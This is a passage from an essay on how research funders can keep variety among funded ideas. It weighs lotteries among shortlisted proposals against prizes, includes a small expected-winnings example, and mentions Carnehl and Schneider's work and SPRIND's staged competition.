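A lottery can protect variety within a single programme. Reviewers remove the weak proposals, then the funder draws the winners at random, as New Zealand's Health Research Council has done for some grants since 2013. If AISI had drawn 60 winners from its shortlist of 101, and ten of the shortlisted proposals had been on an unpopular subject, about six of those ten would have won. A panel that disliked the subject might have funded none. But a lottery doesn't use whatever the reviewers know about which good proposals are best, and it can't help an idea that never reaches the shortlist.

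With a prize, a funder doesn't have to pick a team in advance, but teams can still crowd into the same approach, as the labs do on their own. If the 100 in the two-approach example were prize money, both teams would still choose A. An extra 10 for solving the problem with B would raise a team's expected winnings from B to 25.5, just above the 25 it expects from A, so one team would switch to B. The bonus would cost the funder 3 on average.

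Teams competing for a prize have to pay for their research first, which is difficult for a university group or a small company. In an earlier version of their paper, Carnehl and Schneider conclude that a funder needs to promise rewards for success to get researchers to attempt moonshots, and should also reduce their costs beforehand so that they put in more effort. SPRIND's competition does some of both, since its teams get money at the start of each stage and the most successful get more.
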